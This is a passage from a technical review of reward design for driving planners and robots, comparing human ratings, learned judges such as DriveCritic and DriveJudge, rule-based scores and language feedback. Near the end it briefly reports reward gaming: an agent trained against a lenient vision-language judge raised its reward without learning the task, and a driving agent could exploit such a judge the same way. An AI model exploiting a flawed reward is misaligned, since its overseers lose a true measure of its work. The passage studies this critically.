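*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) gives its model different forms of feedback in separate rounds. In a task where a robot unlocks a door, the first round used statistics and records of what the robot did, and the second used preferences between successful and failed attempts. The success rate rose sharply after the second round. But the preferences came from the training results, not from people, and they arrived after the earlier feedback had already improved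 the reward function, so the order of the rounds may have contributed to the rise as much as the form of feedback.

Some newer work leaves people out of the search. *MLREF* (2026) still uses Eureka as a baseline, on 17 robot tasks, with a newer DeepSeek model writing the reward functions. Leaving people out works where a program can measure success, such as whether a robot hand has turned an object the right way up.

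## Numerical ratings of planned trajectories: Waymo's rater scores

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, asked raters to score five-second trajectories that software had drawn onto recordings of real traffic, whereas REvolve's raters watched finished drives. The scores are part of WOD-E2E, a public dataset for testing end-to-end planners, which use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. Many of these planners are now built on language models that can also interpret images. The feedback is purely numerical, and people only have to rate each scene once because a formula then uses their scores to rate any new plan for that scene.

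### How Waymo chose the scenes

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so Waymo searched driving logs for rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that used both rules (for example, a neighbouring car cutting in aggressively) and Gemini, Google's language model. In one set of logs covering 6.39 million miles, the search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of the results, or about 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a 2025 competition that used the dataset, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

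The dataset contains 4,021 clips in eleven categories, such as construction sites, cyclists, and animals or debris on the road. Of these clips, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo publishes the raters' scores for the validation clips only. It keeps the scores for the test clips secret and uses them to evaluate leaderboard entries.

### How the raters scored

Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts. For each clip, the raters watched the whole video and found the critical moment, the earliest point at which the problem was visible to the cameras. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment, and software reduced these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters picked three, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10.

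Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Taken literally, these rules give 8 points to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision, the same score as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes inefficient progress. But raters could deduct more when faults combined, and Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe trajectory, so raters probably deducted more than 2 points for collisions in practice.

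### The Rater Feedback Score

A planner's new trajectory will rarely match any of the three exactly. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares its position with theirs after 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated trajectory is a rectangular "trust region", and a plan inside it receives the full human score *s*. Outside the region, the score shrinks to

s × 0.1^(m − 1),

where *m* is the larger of two ratios: the distance ahead or behind divided by its tolerance, and the distance sideways divided by its tolerance. A plan at twice the tolerance therefore keeps only a tenth of the score.

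At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or faster, the tolerances are 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways after 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after 5 seconds. At speeds *v* between 1.4 and 11 m/s, the formula multiplies them by

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6,

and below 1.4 m/s it halves them. It takes the best result among the three rated trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises any final score below 4 to 4. The benchmark averages these scores within each of the eleven categories, then across categories.

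Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) when a cyclist falls over ahead. Trajectory A slows and steers round the cyclist, and the raters give it 9. Trajectory B stops behind the cyclist and gets 7. Trajectory C squeezes past without slowing and gets 3. A new plan follows A's route but speeds up sooner. At 6.2 m/s, the formula multiplies the tolerances by 0.75.

| | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
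|---|---|---|
| Tolerance lengthwise | 3.0 m | 5.4 m |
| Tolerance sideways | 0.75 m | 1.35 m |
| New plan's distance ahead of A | 2.0 m | 6.5 m |
| New plan's distance to the side of A | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Larger ratio, *m* | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Score | 9 | 9 × 0.1^0.20 = 5.6 |

B and C can't raise either score, because C is worth at most 3 points and the plan goes well past where B stops. The plan's RFS is the average of 9 and 5.6, or 7.3.

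Waymo's competition page explains that the lengthwise tolerance is generous because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise. But the tolerance can hide serious mistakes. If B stops 2 m short of the cyclist, a plan that brakes later and stops 2.5 m further on hits the cyclist, yet it stays inside both trust regions and scores 7.

The floor of 4 also has odd effects. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, all three rated trajectories turn left, and the planner scores 4 for turning right. The competition page defines the score slightly differently, matching a plan with the closest rated trajectory and applying the floor only outside the trust regions. Under that definition, a plan that copies C scores 3, while a plan unlike anything the raters saw scores at least 4.

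### Using the scores as a reward

The most direct way to train on the ratings is to use the RFS as the reward. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poutine*, whose planner is a 3-billion-parameter language model that takes in camera images and writes out a path. For each rated scene, the model proposed eight paths, the RFS formula scored them, and training made the paths that scored above the group's average more likely.

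Training on raters' scores from only 479 scenes raised Poutine's test result from 7.91 to 7.99, the highest in the 2025 competition. The gain is small, and the version without this training already scored higher than every other team's entry. Most of the planner's ability came from training on about 94 hours of recorded driving, with captions written by a larger model.

Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than it helped AutoVLA, a similar planner that scored 7.56, because AutoVLA's reward used distance from a reference path instead of human scores. That may be true, but most of the gap between the two planners existed before Poutine's reinforcement learning began.

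Planners may not have much room left to improve on the RFS. On the validation scenes, the path Waymo's car took scores 8.13, according to Rowe and colleagues. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported 8.135 on the test scenes, ahead of the previous best published score of 8.079. The two sets of scenes differ, so this does not prove that the planner drives better than Waymo's car did. But the RFS may soon no longer distinguish the best planners from the recorded driving.

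### VL-DPO: human scores, then a model's choices

*VL-DPO* uses human scores in its first stage and replaces people with Gemini in its second. It starts with MotionLM, a network pretrained to predict how traffic will move. In the first stage, the network learns to imitate the trajectory with the highest human score in each scene. Waymo publishes no scores for its training clips, but five of the six authors work there and may have had access to unpublished ones.

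In the second stage, the original network proposes 12 trajectories per scene. Gemini receives camera images from the last few seconds, a top-down drawing of each trajectory, the car's speed and its route. It describes the scene, identifies hazards, recommends a manoeuvre and picks one trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 comparisons, which train the network through direct preference optimisation. No person makes or checks these comparisons as part of the method.

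The table also includes versions that test the stages separately. The distance error is the average gap over five seconds between the plan and the trajectory the raters scored highest.

| Training | Source of the feedback | RFS | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | none | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | model | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Top-rated trajectory only | human | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
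| Top-rated trajectory, then human pairs | human | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Top-rated trajectory, then Gemini's pairs | human, then model | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The full method raised the RFS by 11.94% over the pretrained network and by 4.07% over imitating the top-rated trajectory. It reduced the distance error by 10.01% and 6.5% respectively. The 10.01% is a little uncertain, because *VL-DPO* elsewhere gives the pretrained network's error as 3.11 m, which would make the reduction 7.6%.

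Most of the 0.87-point gain came from the human scores. Imitating the top-rated trajectory added 0.55 points, and Gemini's pairs added the other 0.32. Without the human stage, Gemini's pairs raised the score by only 0.15 and made the distance error considerably worse.

In the last two rows, Gemini's pairs led to a higher RFS than the human pairs, while the human pairs gave the lowest distance error in the table. The two sets of pairs differ in more than who judged them. Three rated trajectories give at most three human pairs per scene, while Gemini supplied 11. The human pairs compare trajectories that Waymo had prepared for its raters, while Gemini's compare the network's own proposals, including mistakes it is likely to make. A fair test of whether Gemini is a better judge than people would have people choose among the same 12 trajectories.

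The trajectories Gemini picked from the pretrained network's 12 proposals had an average RFS of 7.297, barely above the 7.292 average from always taking the most central proposal. *VL-DPO* attributes the small benefit partly to the trust regions, since improvements inside a region don't change the score. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the RFS provides little evidence that Gemini chose well.

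Training uses only Gemini's choice of trajectory and discards the rest of its output, including the description of hazards that helps it choose. In another version, the network received Gemini's recommended manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", as an input. This version scored 8.06 with a distance error of 2.72 m, close to the full method, but it would require running Gemini during every drive.

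### Tuning for style or safety

Waymo's raters all judged by one standard of good driving. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a system for matching a planner to a particular driving style. It tunes a planner from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto to drive more aggressively, for instance by overtaking a cyclist instead of following.

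Li and colleagues' planner proposes eight trajectories per scene and earns more reward the closer each one comes to the human driver's path, so people's ratings do not directly supply the reward, despite the paper's title. The team first tried labelling driving styles by hand but found it too slow. They then used takeovers, sorted into six classes such as "too conservative", to identify situations in which style matters. From these they built a set of 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving and manually checked clips at random.

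Five professional annotators compared the tuned and original planners on 199 clips, without knowing which was which, and chose the trajectory that better fitted the aggressive style. They rated the tuned planner as good as or better than the original in 75% of cases and preferred the original in the rest. A version that only imitated the same clips was as good or better in 65% of cases. Li and colleagues had picked clips where the original strayed far from the desired style, which made it easier to beat.

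Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveDPO* that TrajHF aligns driving style "without explicitly considering policy safety". The objection seems fair, because Li and colleagues do not report collisions for the planner tuned to be aggressive. They report its distances, variety and the annotators' preferences. TrajHF does filter out unsuitable trajectories before driving, and it scored 94.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that penalises collisions. But the NAVSIM version was not pretrained on Li Auto's data, so it was apparently not the aggressive planner.

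DriveDPO replaces human ratings with NAVSIM's rules, which score a trajectory as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC its time to collision and C its comfort. Unlike Waymo's system of deductions, this formula multiplies the other terms by the first two, so a comfortable trajectory that causes a crash can score zero.

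The planner first learns from a mixture of these scores and similarity to human driving. It then trains on pairs of trajectories. The preferred one scores best on the mixture, and the rejected one is the most human-looking trajectory with a PDMS below 0.3. This teaches the planner to avoid paths that look almost right but lead to a crash. For example, if a person swerves narrowly round an obstacle, a path half a metre to one side may look very similar but hit the obstacle.

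The pairs raised DriveDPO's NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring trajectories raised it only to 89.3, so near misses were more useful for training than obvious failures. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, DriveDPO's driving score was 62.0, compared with 59.9 for the best of four older planners. Its comfort score was 26.8, compared with 43.6 and 46.0 for two of them, so passengers might well find a planner that improved by these rules uncomfortable.

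Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, criticise DriveDPO for wasting trajectories that are not used in a pair. Their method labels each trajectory separately as desirable or undesirable, much like a passenger's "satisfied" or "not satisfied", though the labels again come from rules.

Rules are easy to apply and consistent, but they only work for situations that someone anticipated. Xu and colleagues point out that the PDMS needs the exact positions of everything on the road, which are hard to supply for a flock of birds. It also penalises a car for leaving the road to avoid a collision, even though a human rater would understand the reason. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk.

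### What the raters could not see

Waymo's raters judged each trajectory against the recorded traffic, which was responding to the path Waymo's car actually drove. Suppose a trajectory merges in front of a van. In the recording, Waymo's car stayed in its lane and the van kept going, so the trajectory appears to end in a collision, although the van's driver might have braked for a real merge. Raters can also make the opposite mistake, because a trajectory that stops abruptly may look safe if the car behind happened to be turning off.

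The raters could also move through the whole clip and check how each trajectory fitted with what happened next, whereas a planner has to decide before it happens.

The conference version of the dataset paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), tests how much the missing reactions matter by having the car follow the rated trajectories in a simulator where other road users react. The trajectory with the best human score was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases. The trajectory with the lowest distance error was the simulator's best in 51% of cases, compared with 33% expected from choosing at random among three.

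This is good evidence for the raters' judgement, though the simulated reactions only approximate how people drive. It is weaker evidence for the RFS as a measure of new planners, because the test used trajectories that people had already scored. The test therefore hardly tried out the trust regions, and it did not let a planner correct its course as the scene unfolded.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares whole planners. It found no significant correlation between distance error and driving scores in CARLA, but the PDMS correlated strongly with those scores (rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners). A similar comparison for the RFS would be more convincing than the 82% figure.

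A score also doesn't show what the rater disliked. Under Waymo's rules, an 8 can mean a near miss, a broken traffic law, a late reaction, or needless braking combined with slow progress. If each of the five criteria counts once, 32 combinations of faults produce only nine scores. The raters had to consider the criteria separately to reach the total, so publishing the five judgements would have taken very little extra work. A planner could then be trained on much more information, for example that a trajectory was safe but hesitant.

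Neither version of the Waymo paper gives a figure for agreement between raters. Li and colleagues don't report one for their five annotators either, although they warn that human annotations can be subjective and inconsistent. Random disagreement may not matter much for Waymo's leaderboard, because random errors of about a point per scene would shift a planner's mean score over 1,505 test scenes by only about 0.03. Such errors matter more in training, where the planner may learn the wrong preference from a single scene.

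Averaging the scores would not remove a bias that all the raters share. Waymo instructed them to deduct points for overly conservative braking and for hesitation, so the scores favour fairly brisk driving, even though a nervous passenger might have given some of the more cautious trajectories a 10.

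## Models that stand in for the experts

Waymo's formula can score a new plan only in scenes that people have already rated. Because expert time is scarce, several groups use a limited set of human judgements to build a model that can assess any number of new drives. GPT-4 assessed driving as SurrealDriver's CoachAgent, and Gemini picked trajectories for *VL-DPO*, but neither was specially trained to judge driving.

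### A judge for ambiguous paths

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the better of two planned paths. They began with the faults of the EPDMS, an extended version of NAVSIM's PDMS that also scores lane keeping, driving direction and obedience to traffic lights. Trained operators drove the cars in NAVSIM's recordings, yet their paths averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1. They lost points on lane keeping, for example, because the rule gives zero to any car that stays more than 0.5 m from the lane's centre for over 2 seconds, even when passing a stopped vehicle.

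The group collected 5,730 pairs of paths in which such rules might mislead. Each pair matches the human driver's path with an alternative from a large stock. In 3,289 "lane pairs", one path leaves the lane and makes clearly more progress, while the other stays in the lane. The other 2,441 are "progress pairs", in which the human driver went slowly, the alternative is faster, and both have perfect scores on everything else. The judge must decide whether the driver was sensibly cautious or just slow.

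The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a written guideline along the way and discarding pairs that were too unclear. The group labelled the 4,564 training pairs automatically. It marked the human driver's path as better in all 2,626 lane pairs, because the author had preferred that path in 91.7% of the lane pairs in the test set. GPT-5 labelled the 1,938 progress pairs, following instructions distilled from the guideline. Those instructions had given 82% agreement with the author on test pairs. If both rates of disagreement hold for the training pairs, about one training label in eight differs from what the author would have chosen.

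Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-5 received the labels for 1,100 pairs and wrote reasoning that led to each label, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate this reasoning. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing the labelled path and using the right format. The model's agreement with the author rose from 48.0% to 64.5% after the first stage and 76.0% after the second. Reinforcement learning without the first stage didn't help.

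The EPDMS agreed with the author on only 41.4% of pairs, but the test was harsh because the group had looked for pairs on which the EPDMS tends to fail. GPT-5 without the guideline agreed with the author on 55.2%. The *DriveCritic* project page gives higher figures for the EPDMS (46.6%) and GPT-5 (60.9%), and the same 76.0% for the trained model.

The author preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78.2%, so a program that always picked the human path would beat DriveCritic's 76.0%. DriveCritic is not told which path is the human one, so its score is still an achievement. But it may have learned partly to spot paths that look human, especially as more than half of its training labels came from a rule that always favours the human driver's path.

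### Deciding which rules apply

DriveCritic's choices don't give a planner a score. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, kept the EPDMS rules, which measure distances and collisions precisely, and trained a model to decide which of seven rules make sense in a given scene. Software then calculates

S = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × Σ g·w·s / Σ g·w,

where *s* is a path's score on a rule, *w* is the rule's weight, and *g* is 1 if the model marks the rule as useful and 0 if it marks it as questionable. The product covers collisions, the drivable area and driving direction, and the sums cover the other rules.

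A car may briefly enter the oncoming lane to get round a construction zone. If it scores 0 for driving direction, its whole score becomes 0. If the model marks the driving-direction rule as questionable, that factor becomes 1 and no longer affects the result. In a published example of this kind, DriveJudge gave the drive full marks.

To train the model, Sun and colleagues looked for recordings in which human drivers scored badly on the rules. Annotators watched 10,732 segments and decided whether the driving was reasonable. If a drive was reasonable but scored below a threshold on some rule, the group labelled that rule as irrelevant to the scene. For instance, if a driver reasonably made an emergency stop and scored low on progress, the progress rule would be labelled irrelevant. One yes-or-no answer can therefore supply labels for all seven rules.

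This inference can be wrong because a reasonable drive may still contain a real fault. If a driver handles a junction well but brakes jerkily, the method labels comfort as irrelevant there. It treats time to collision the same way, although the model's prompt describes collision risk as always critical. The annotators also wrote short justifications that could have shown which low scores they had excused, but the training method uses only their yes-or-no answers.

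Sun and colleagues measured how well each judge separated reasonable from unreasonable driving on 1,083 test drives. They used AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50%. They also tested each judge's agreement with DriveCritic's preference labels.

| Judge | AUC | Agreement on the better path |
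|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.67% | 56.50% |
| Gemini 3.1, no special training | 56.61% | 55.45% |
| DriveCritic | – | 76.33% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.90% | 82.83% |

The first result is good evidence for combining a model with rules. A smaller DriveJudge reached 77.95%, while a model trained to give a score directly, without the rules, reached 68.67%. The EPDMS was again at a disadvantage, because every test drive came from a search for human driving with low EPDMS scores.

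The preference result is much less convincing. Sun and colleagues removed 304 of DriveCritic's 1,166 test pairs by hand because they considered them ambiguous. One of their baselines picks whichever path is closer to the human driver's, so it must always pick the human path. It was right on 608 of the remaining 862 pairs (70.53%). DriveCritic's author had preferred the human path in 912 of the original 1,166 pairs, so the human path must have been the preferred one in all 304 removed pairs.

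The number 304 is also how many progress pairs the human driver had won, so the filter seems to have removed every pair in which the author thought the driver was right to be cautious and kept the 199 in which the author thought the driver was too slow. A judge that always favours the faster path would get all 199 right. The EPDMS favours the faster path in these pairs, which would explain why its agreement rose from 41.4% to 56.5%.

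DriveJudge's training pairs went through the same kind of filter, so part of what its smaller version learned from them may be that faster is better. That training raised its agreement with the labels from 58.82% to 80.63% of test pairs.

The choice between DriveJudge and the EPDMS has so far made little difference to how planners rank. DriveJudge gave all eight planners that Sun and colleagues tested higher scores than the EPDMS did, but the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent planners.

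### Critiques without a human critic

Other groups train models to write critiques. The driving network in *Feedback-Guided Autonomous Driving* (2024) is a language model that also interprets camera images. It first learned to plan paths in CARLA by imitating an expert program. Software then checked its plans for five faults: hitting a vehicle, hitting a pedestrian, violating a traffic light, straying from the route, and straying from the expert's path. For each fault, the software produced a sentence such as "Collision with vehicle at 1.5 seconds in the future". The network learned to write these sentences about its first plan and then produce a corrected one.

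The agent's driving score rose from 72.45 to 81.60 on four routes in four kinds of weather. The version with feedback had an extra stage of training, so some of the improvement may have come from training for longer.

These critiques are more exact than a passenger's. One gives a deviation from the route as 3.99 m, so the network receives the size of the error directly. But the software can only report the five faults that the researchers programmed it to detect, which don't include discomfort.

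In *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed sentences with reports from a larger model to address a problem with numerical rewards. If a driving model makes eight attempts at a difficult scene and all eight score zero, the scores provide no basis for favoring any of them.

The larger model receives a failed path and the path the human driver took. It writes a report on the chosen manoeuvre, the reasoning, safety and efficiency, and suggests a correction. The driving model tries again with the report in its prompt, and the new path can enter training only if its PDMS is higher than that of every earlier attempt. A mistaken report therefore wastes an attempt but is unlikely to harm training, provided the PDMS ranks the paths correctly.

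### Reflecting before driving

In *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the driving model criticises its own plan before the car moves. It writes down what it intends to do, predicts a top-down picture of how the scene would develop, comments on the risks, and then plans the final path.

It learned from comments written by a vision-language model rather than by people. The researchers ran a basic planner on NAVSIM's training scenes and took the 4,000 with the lowest PDMS. For each one, the simulator drew the future scene that the flawed plan would lead to. The vision-language model then wrote a reflection on the plan, the drawing and the PDMS. The human driver's path served as the correct answer.

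Reflection brought modest gains. A version that reflected in every scene scored 0.2 points higher on the PDMS than one that never did, and took 3.03 seconds per scene instead of 1.46. The final version reflected in about a fifth of scenes and scored 91.3, taking 1.70 seconds per scene. In a separate comparison, a version with neither written reflections nor predicted pictures scored 89.9. Versions with only one of the two scored 90.5 and 90.6, so written reflections seem to help about as much as predicted pictures.

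When reinforcement learning rewarded only the PDMS, the score rose, but the share of scenes with a reflection fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. To counter this decline in reflection, Chen and colleagues added a reward for reflecting in hard scenes, which raised the score by another 1.6 points. Too much reflection also seemed to lower the score, which was 90.1 in a setting that led the model to reflect in 34.8% of scenes.

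The PDMS was used to select the hard scenes, inform the reflections, supply part of the reward and grade the result, so any fault in it would be hard to notice. The final model scores 91.3, slightly above the 91.0 of Luo and colleagues' model. Many passengers would not accept the trade behind that lead, since the final model makes more progress (88.5 against 85.3) but is worse at avoiding collisions (98.0 against 98.9).

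### How a judge's errors spread

The machine rater DriveCritic learned one researcher's idea of good driving through a guideline, GPT-5 and a blanket rule about lane pairs. DriveJudge, another rater, trained on DriveCritic's labels, so it also learned some of GPT-5's mistakes. Machine critics instead rely on the researchers' list of faults or the weights in the PDMS, with almost no input from individual raters, and they treat the path of a human driver or an expert program as correct.

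Unlike a bare preference for path A, a critique such as "collision at 1.5 seconds" makes a claim that an engineer can check. DriveCritic's written reasoning is useful for the same reason. Sun and colleagues describe a scene in which DriveCritic stated that no vehicle was blocking the road, when one was, and then chose the wrong path.

A human rater's slip spoils one label, but a trained judge repeats its error in every similar scene, for every agent that learns from it. DriveCritic, for example, has no information about how a scene changes over time, so it can misjudge changing traffic lights. If an agent learned from DriveCritic's choices, more training scenes would not correct this error.

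*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its judge as the reward for training a driving model, which neither the DriveCritic nor the DriveJudge paper does. The judge has 1 billion parameters and estimates a path's PDMS from a camera image. It answered questions about collisions correctly 80.6% of the time. The researchers tested the trained driving model in Bench2Drive.

| Reward used in training | Driving score | Comfort |
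|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| PDMS estimated by the judge | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| PDMS calculated from exact positions | 55.0 | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDMS plus the judge's scores for legality and following directions | 57.1 | 11.4 |

The judge provided about three-quarters of the improvement that the exact calculation did, which is impressive for such a small model. Its errors may explain the 3.6-point gap, but not the fall in comfort, which was even larger when the reward was exact. That fall is probably due to the PDMS, which gives nearly every path in the training data full marks for comfort and so offers little reason to drive smoothly.

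The judge was much less useful for choosing among finished plans. When it picked one of four plans, the average PDMS rose by 0.2 points, while perfect choices would have added 2.7. Four plans from a good planner are often similar, so a scoring error too small to matter much in training can easily change which one the judge picks.

Training can also fail completely. In a robotics experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge was a vision-language model that often marked the task as complete before the robot had finished it. The reward rose during training, but the robot never learned the task. A driving agent could exploit a lenient judge in the same way.

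### Consistency and fresh human labels

Supporters of machine judges can reply that people are unreliable too, since raters get tired and change their standards. A fixed model applies the same criteria to every drive, and researchers can test it against new human labels at any time.

The claim that these models are consistent is only partly true. Song and colleagues showed DriveCritic every test pair twice, reversing the order of the paths the second time, and it chose the same path 81.8% of the time. Given its accuracy in each order, it was right both times on about 67% of pairs. When its two answers matched, they were correct about 82% of the time, so researchers could accept those answers and send the 18% of pairs where the answers differed to a person.

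Audits are stronger evidence if the human labels are new. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), which uses a model to score written reasoning about driving, provides a good example. The judge and its prompt were fixed before anyone examined the human labels. Two annotators then scored 200 outputs without seeing the judge's scores or which model had produced each output. On one measure, the judge's score was within one point of the human score, on a scale from 0 to 8, in 88.5% of cases.

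Testing a judge on labels that helped tune it greatly overstates its agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge used for a task other than driving agreed with people 80% of the time on the small subset used to adjust it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set. DriveCritic's test is somewhat exposed to this problem because the rule for labelling lane pairs came from the author's choices on the test set.

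Even if the judge does well in an audit of 200 random cases, the audit can miss a dangerous weakness. If one scene in a hundred has a changing traffic light, the sample will contain about two, and the judge could get both wrong and still look excellent. Auditors need to add cases from rare and risky situations. They also need to repeat the audit on an agent's new paths after it has trained on the judge, since those are the most likely to score well because of the judge's mistakes. Each of the 200 outputs also had only one human score, so the audit cannot show whether the judge differed from the annotators more than two people would have differed from each other.

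## Experiments that compare ratings with language directly

A person or a trained model can give feedback as a score or a sentence. A fair test of which kind improves an agent more would be simple to design. Two groups of people would watch the same drives by the same agent for the same length of time. One group would rate the drives, and the other would say what was wrong. Held-out raters would then compare the agent improved with ratings to the one improved with critiques.

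No published driving study appears to have compared ratings with language directly. REvolve collected choices and ticked reasons together, so its results cannot show the effect of each separately. The closest driving experiments either add a reason to a choice or compare speech with steering. Direct comparisons of ratings with free language come from work on robot arms and text.

### Choices with and without a reason

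In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan taught a simulated car the driving preferences of ten students. Each student answered 20 questions by picking the better of two paths. In another 20, they also picked the feature most responsible for their choice, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars. The software learned a separate reward function from each set of answers, and the students compared the resulting paths in ten new situations. They preferred the path learned from the second set 74% of the time.

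The two versions also differed in ways other than the reasons. The software picked questions to suit each version, and the pairs in the richer version differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier to judge. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently people chose. By their formula, people would pick the better of two paths whose rewards differ by 1 about 83% of the time in the plain version and over 99% of the time in the richer one. The students also felt that naming a reason helped them compare the paths. A control that asked for reasons but discarded them would show how much of the benefit came from choosing more carefully.

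People don't always know the reasons for their preferences. In a simulation with one set of preferences, the car learned better when the simulated users could answer "I don't know" than when they had to name a feature every time.

A newer method lets a safety reason change how strongly a choice counts. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a car-racing game, where real users compared short clips and marked whether the car had driven onto grass. In a harder version, they could also mark potholes and collisions with other cars. Ordinary preference learning gives the chosen clip a label of 1, which pushes the reward model to make that clip's lead in predicted reward as large as possible. With the paper's example weights, a choice made for safety keeps the label 1 and any other choice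 gets 0.75, so the safety reason works mainly by making the other choices count for less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, satisfies a label of 0.75.

They report that preferences produced substantially better driving than the other types of feedback they tried, and that safety reasons could make the car significantly safer but sometimes made it perform worse. However, the simplest version records a tie when both clips are unsafe, which wrongly teaches the reward model to score them equally even when one car brushes the grass and the other leaves the track altogether.

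### Speech against steering

In both of those studies, people picked their reasons from a list. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let people say whatever they liked while correcting a simulated car with a steering wheel. The car's reward was a weighted sum of up to six features, including its distance from traffic cones, puddles and other cars. For each feature, the software changes the weight by

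(u · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · u + 1),

where ΔΦ is how much the steering correction changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the words. The uncertainty *u* is small when the words are clear, and Λ is large for features that the words do not concern.

Suppose a driver steers away from a cone, with ΔΦ = 0.4, μ = 1 and Λ = 1. If the driver says "Stay away from the cones" and *u* is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.95, close to the value from the words alone. If the driver only says "Careful!" and *u* is 10, it rises by 0.45, close to the value from the steering alone.

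With simulated drivers, nearly all the benefit came from language. In the hardest scenario, the error in the learned weights was 0.202 with language alone and 0.206 with language and steering together. But when 15 non-experts used the system, the combination had a significantly lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040).

Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to how people talk. Their simulated drivers made remarks that matched the car's features, while real people said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of those features. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The language-only version also used some information from steering, because the language model received a description of what the correction had changed, and it performed worse without that description.

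The experiment also gave people an unusually clear task, because they first saw the driving they were supposed to teach. The results therefore show how well each form of feedback conveys a known goal, but a passenger who dislikes a turn may not know what a better one would look like.

### Turning a sentence into a direction

The most direct comparison of choices with free language used robot arms. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of giving feedback. One was to pick the better of two movements, and the other was to watch a single movement and say how it should change, as in "move farther from the stove".

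To learn from such a sentence, the system first has to connect it to movement. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of movements, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differed from A. One network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, which gives it a position in an abstract space. A language model turns the sentence into an arrow, ψ, in the same space. Training reduces

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)),

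where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The loss is small when the arrow points from A towards B. At this stage the sentences only describe differences, so "move faster" can label a pair even if nobody wants the robot to be faster.

When a user later watches a movement and comments on it, the system adds the arrow to the movement's position to get an imaginary improved movement, φ + ψ. The reward model learns from the comment that the improved movement should earn a higher reward than both the original and the imaginary movements that other comments would have produced. The second comparison assumes that people mention the change that would help most.

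A simplified case with two features shows why this can teach more than a choice. Suppose the reward is

w_s × speed + w_d × distance from the stove,

and movement A is 0.3 units slower than B and 0.4 units farther from the stove. A user who picks A reveals only that 0.4·w_d is greater than 0.3·w_s. That would be true of someone who cares about the stove, but also of someone who just wants a slower robot. A user who says "farther from the stove" reveals that w_d is positive. Because they could have said "faster" or "slower" instead, the system also infers that w_d is larger than w_s in either direction.

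That last inference can be wrong. A passenger may care most about pedestrian safety but comment on the braking, because the car already handles pedestrians well.

In simulation, the reward model learned faster from sentences than from choices on two tasks, picking up a cube and pushing a button. Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 questions by choosing and 20 by commenting, and half of them started with each method. After every five questions, they rated the movement that the system currently ranked highest.

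Those ratings were significantly better overall with commenting (p < 0.05). In a survey afterwards, commenting scored 23.9% higher on average than choosing. Nine people found commenting time-efficient, compared with one for choosing, and eight found it adaptable, compared with three. However, more people found choosing convenient (eight, compared with six for commenting).

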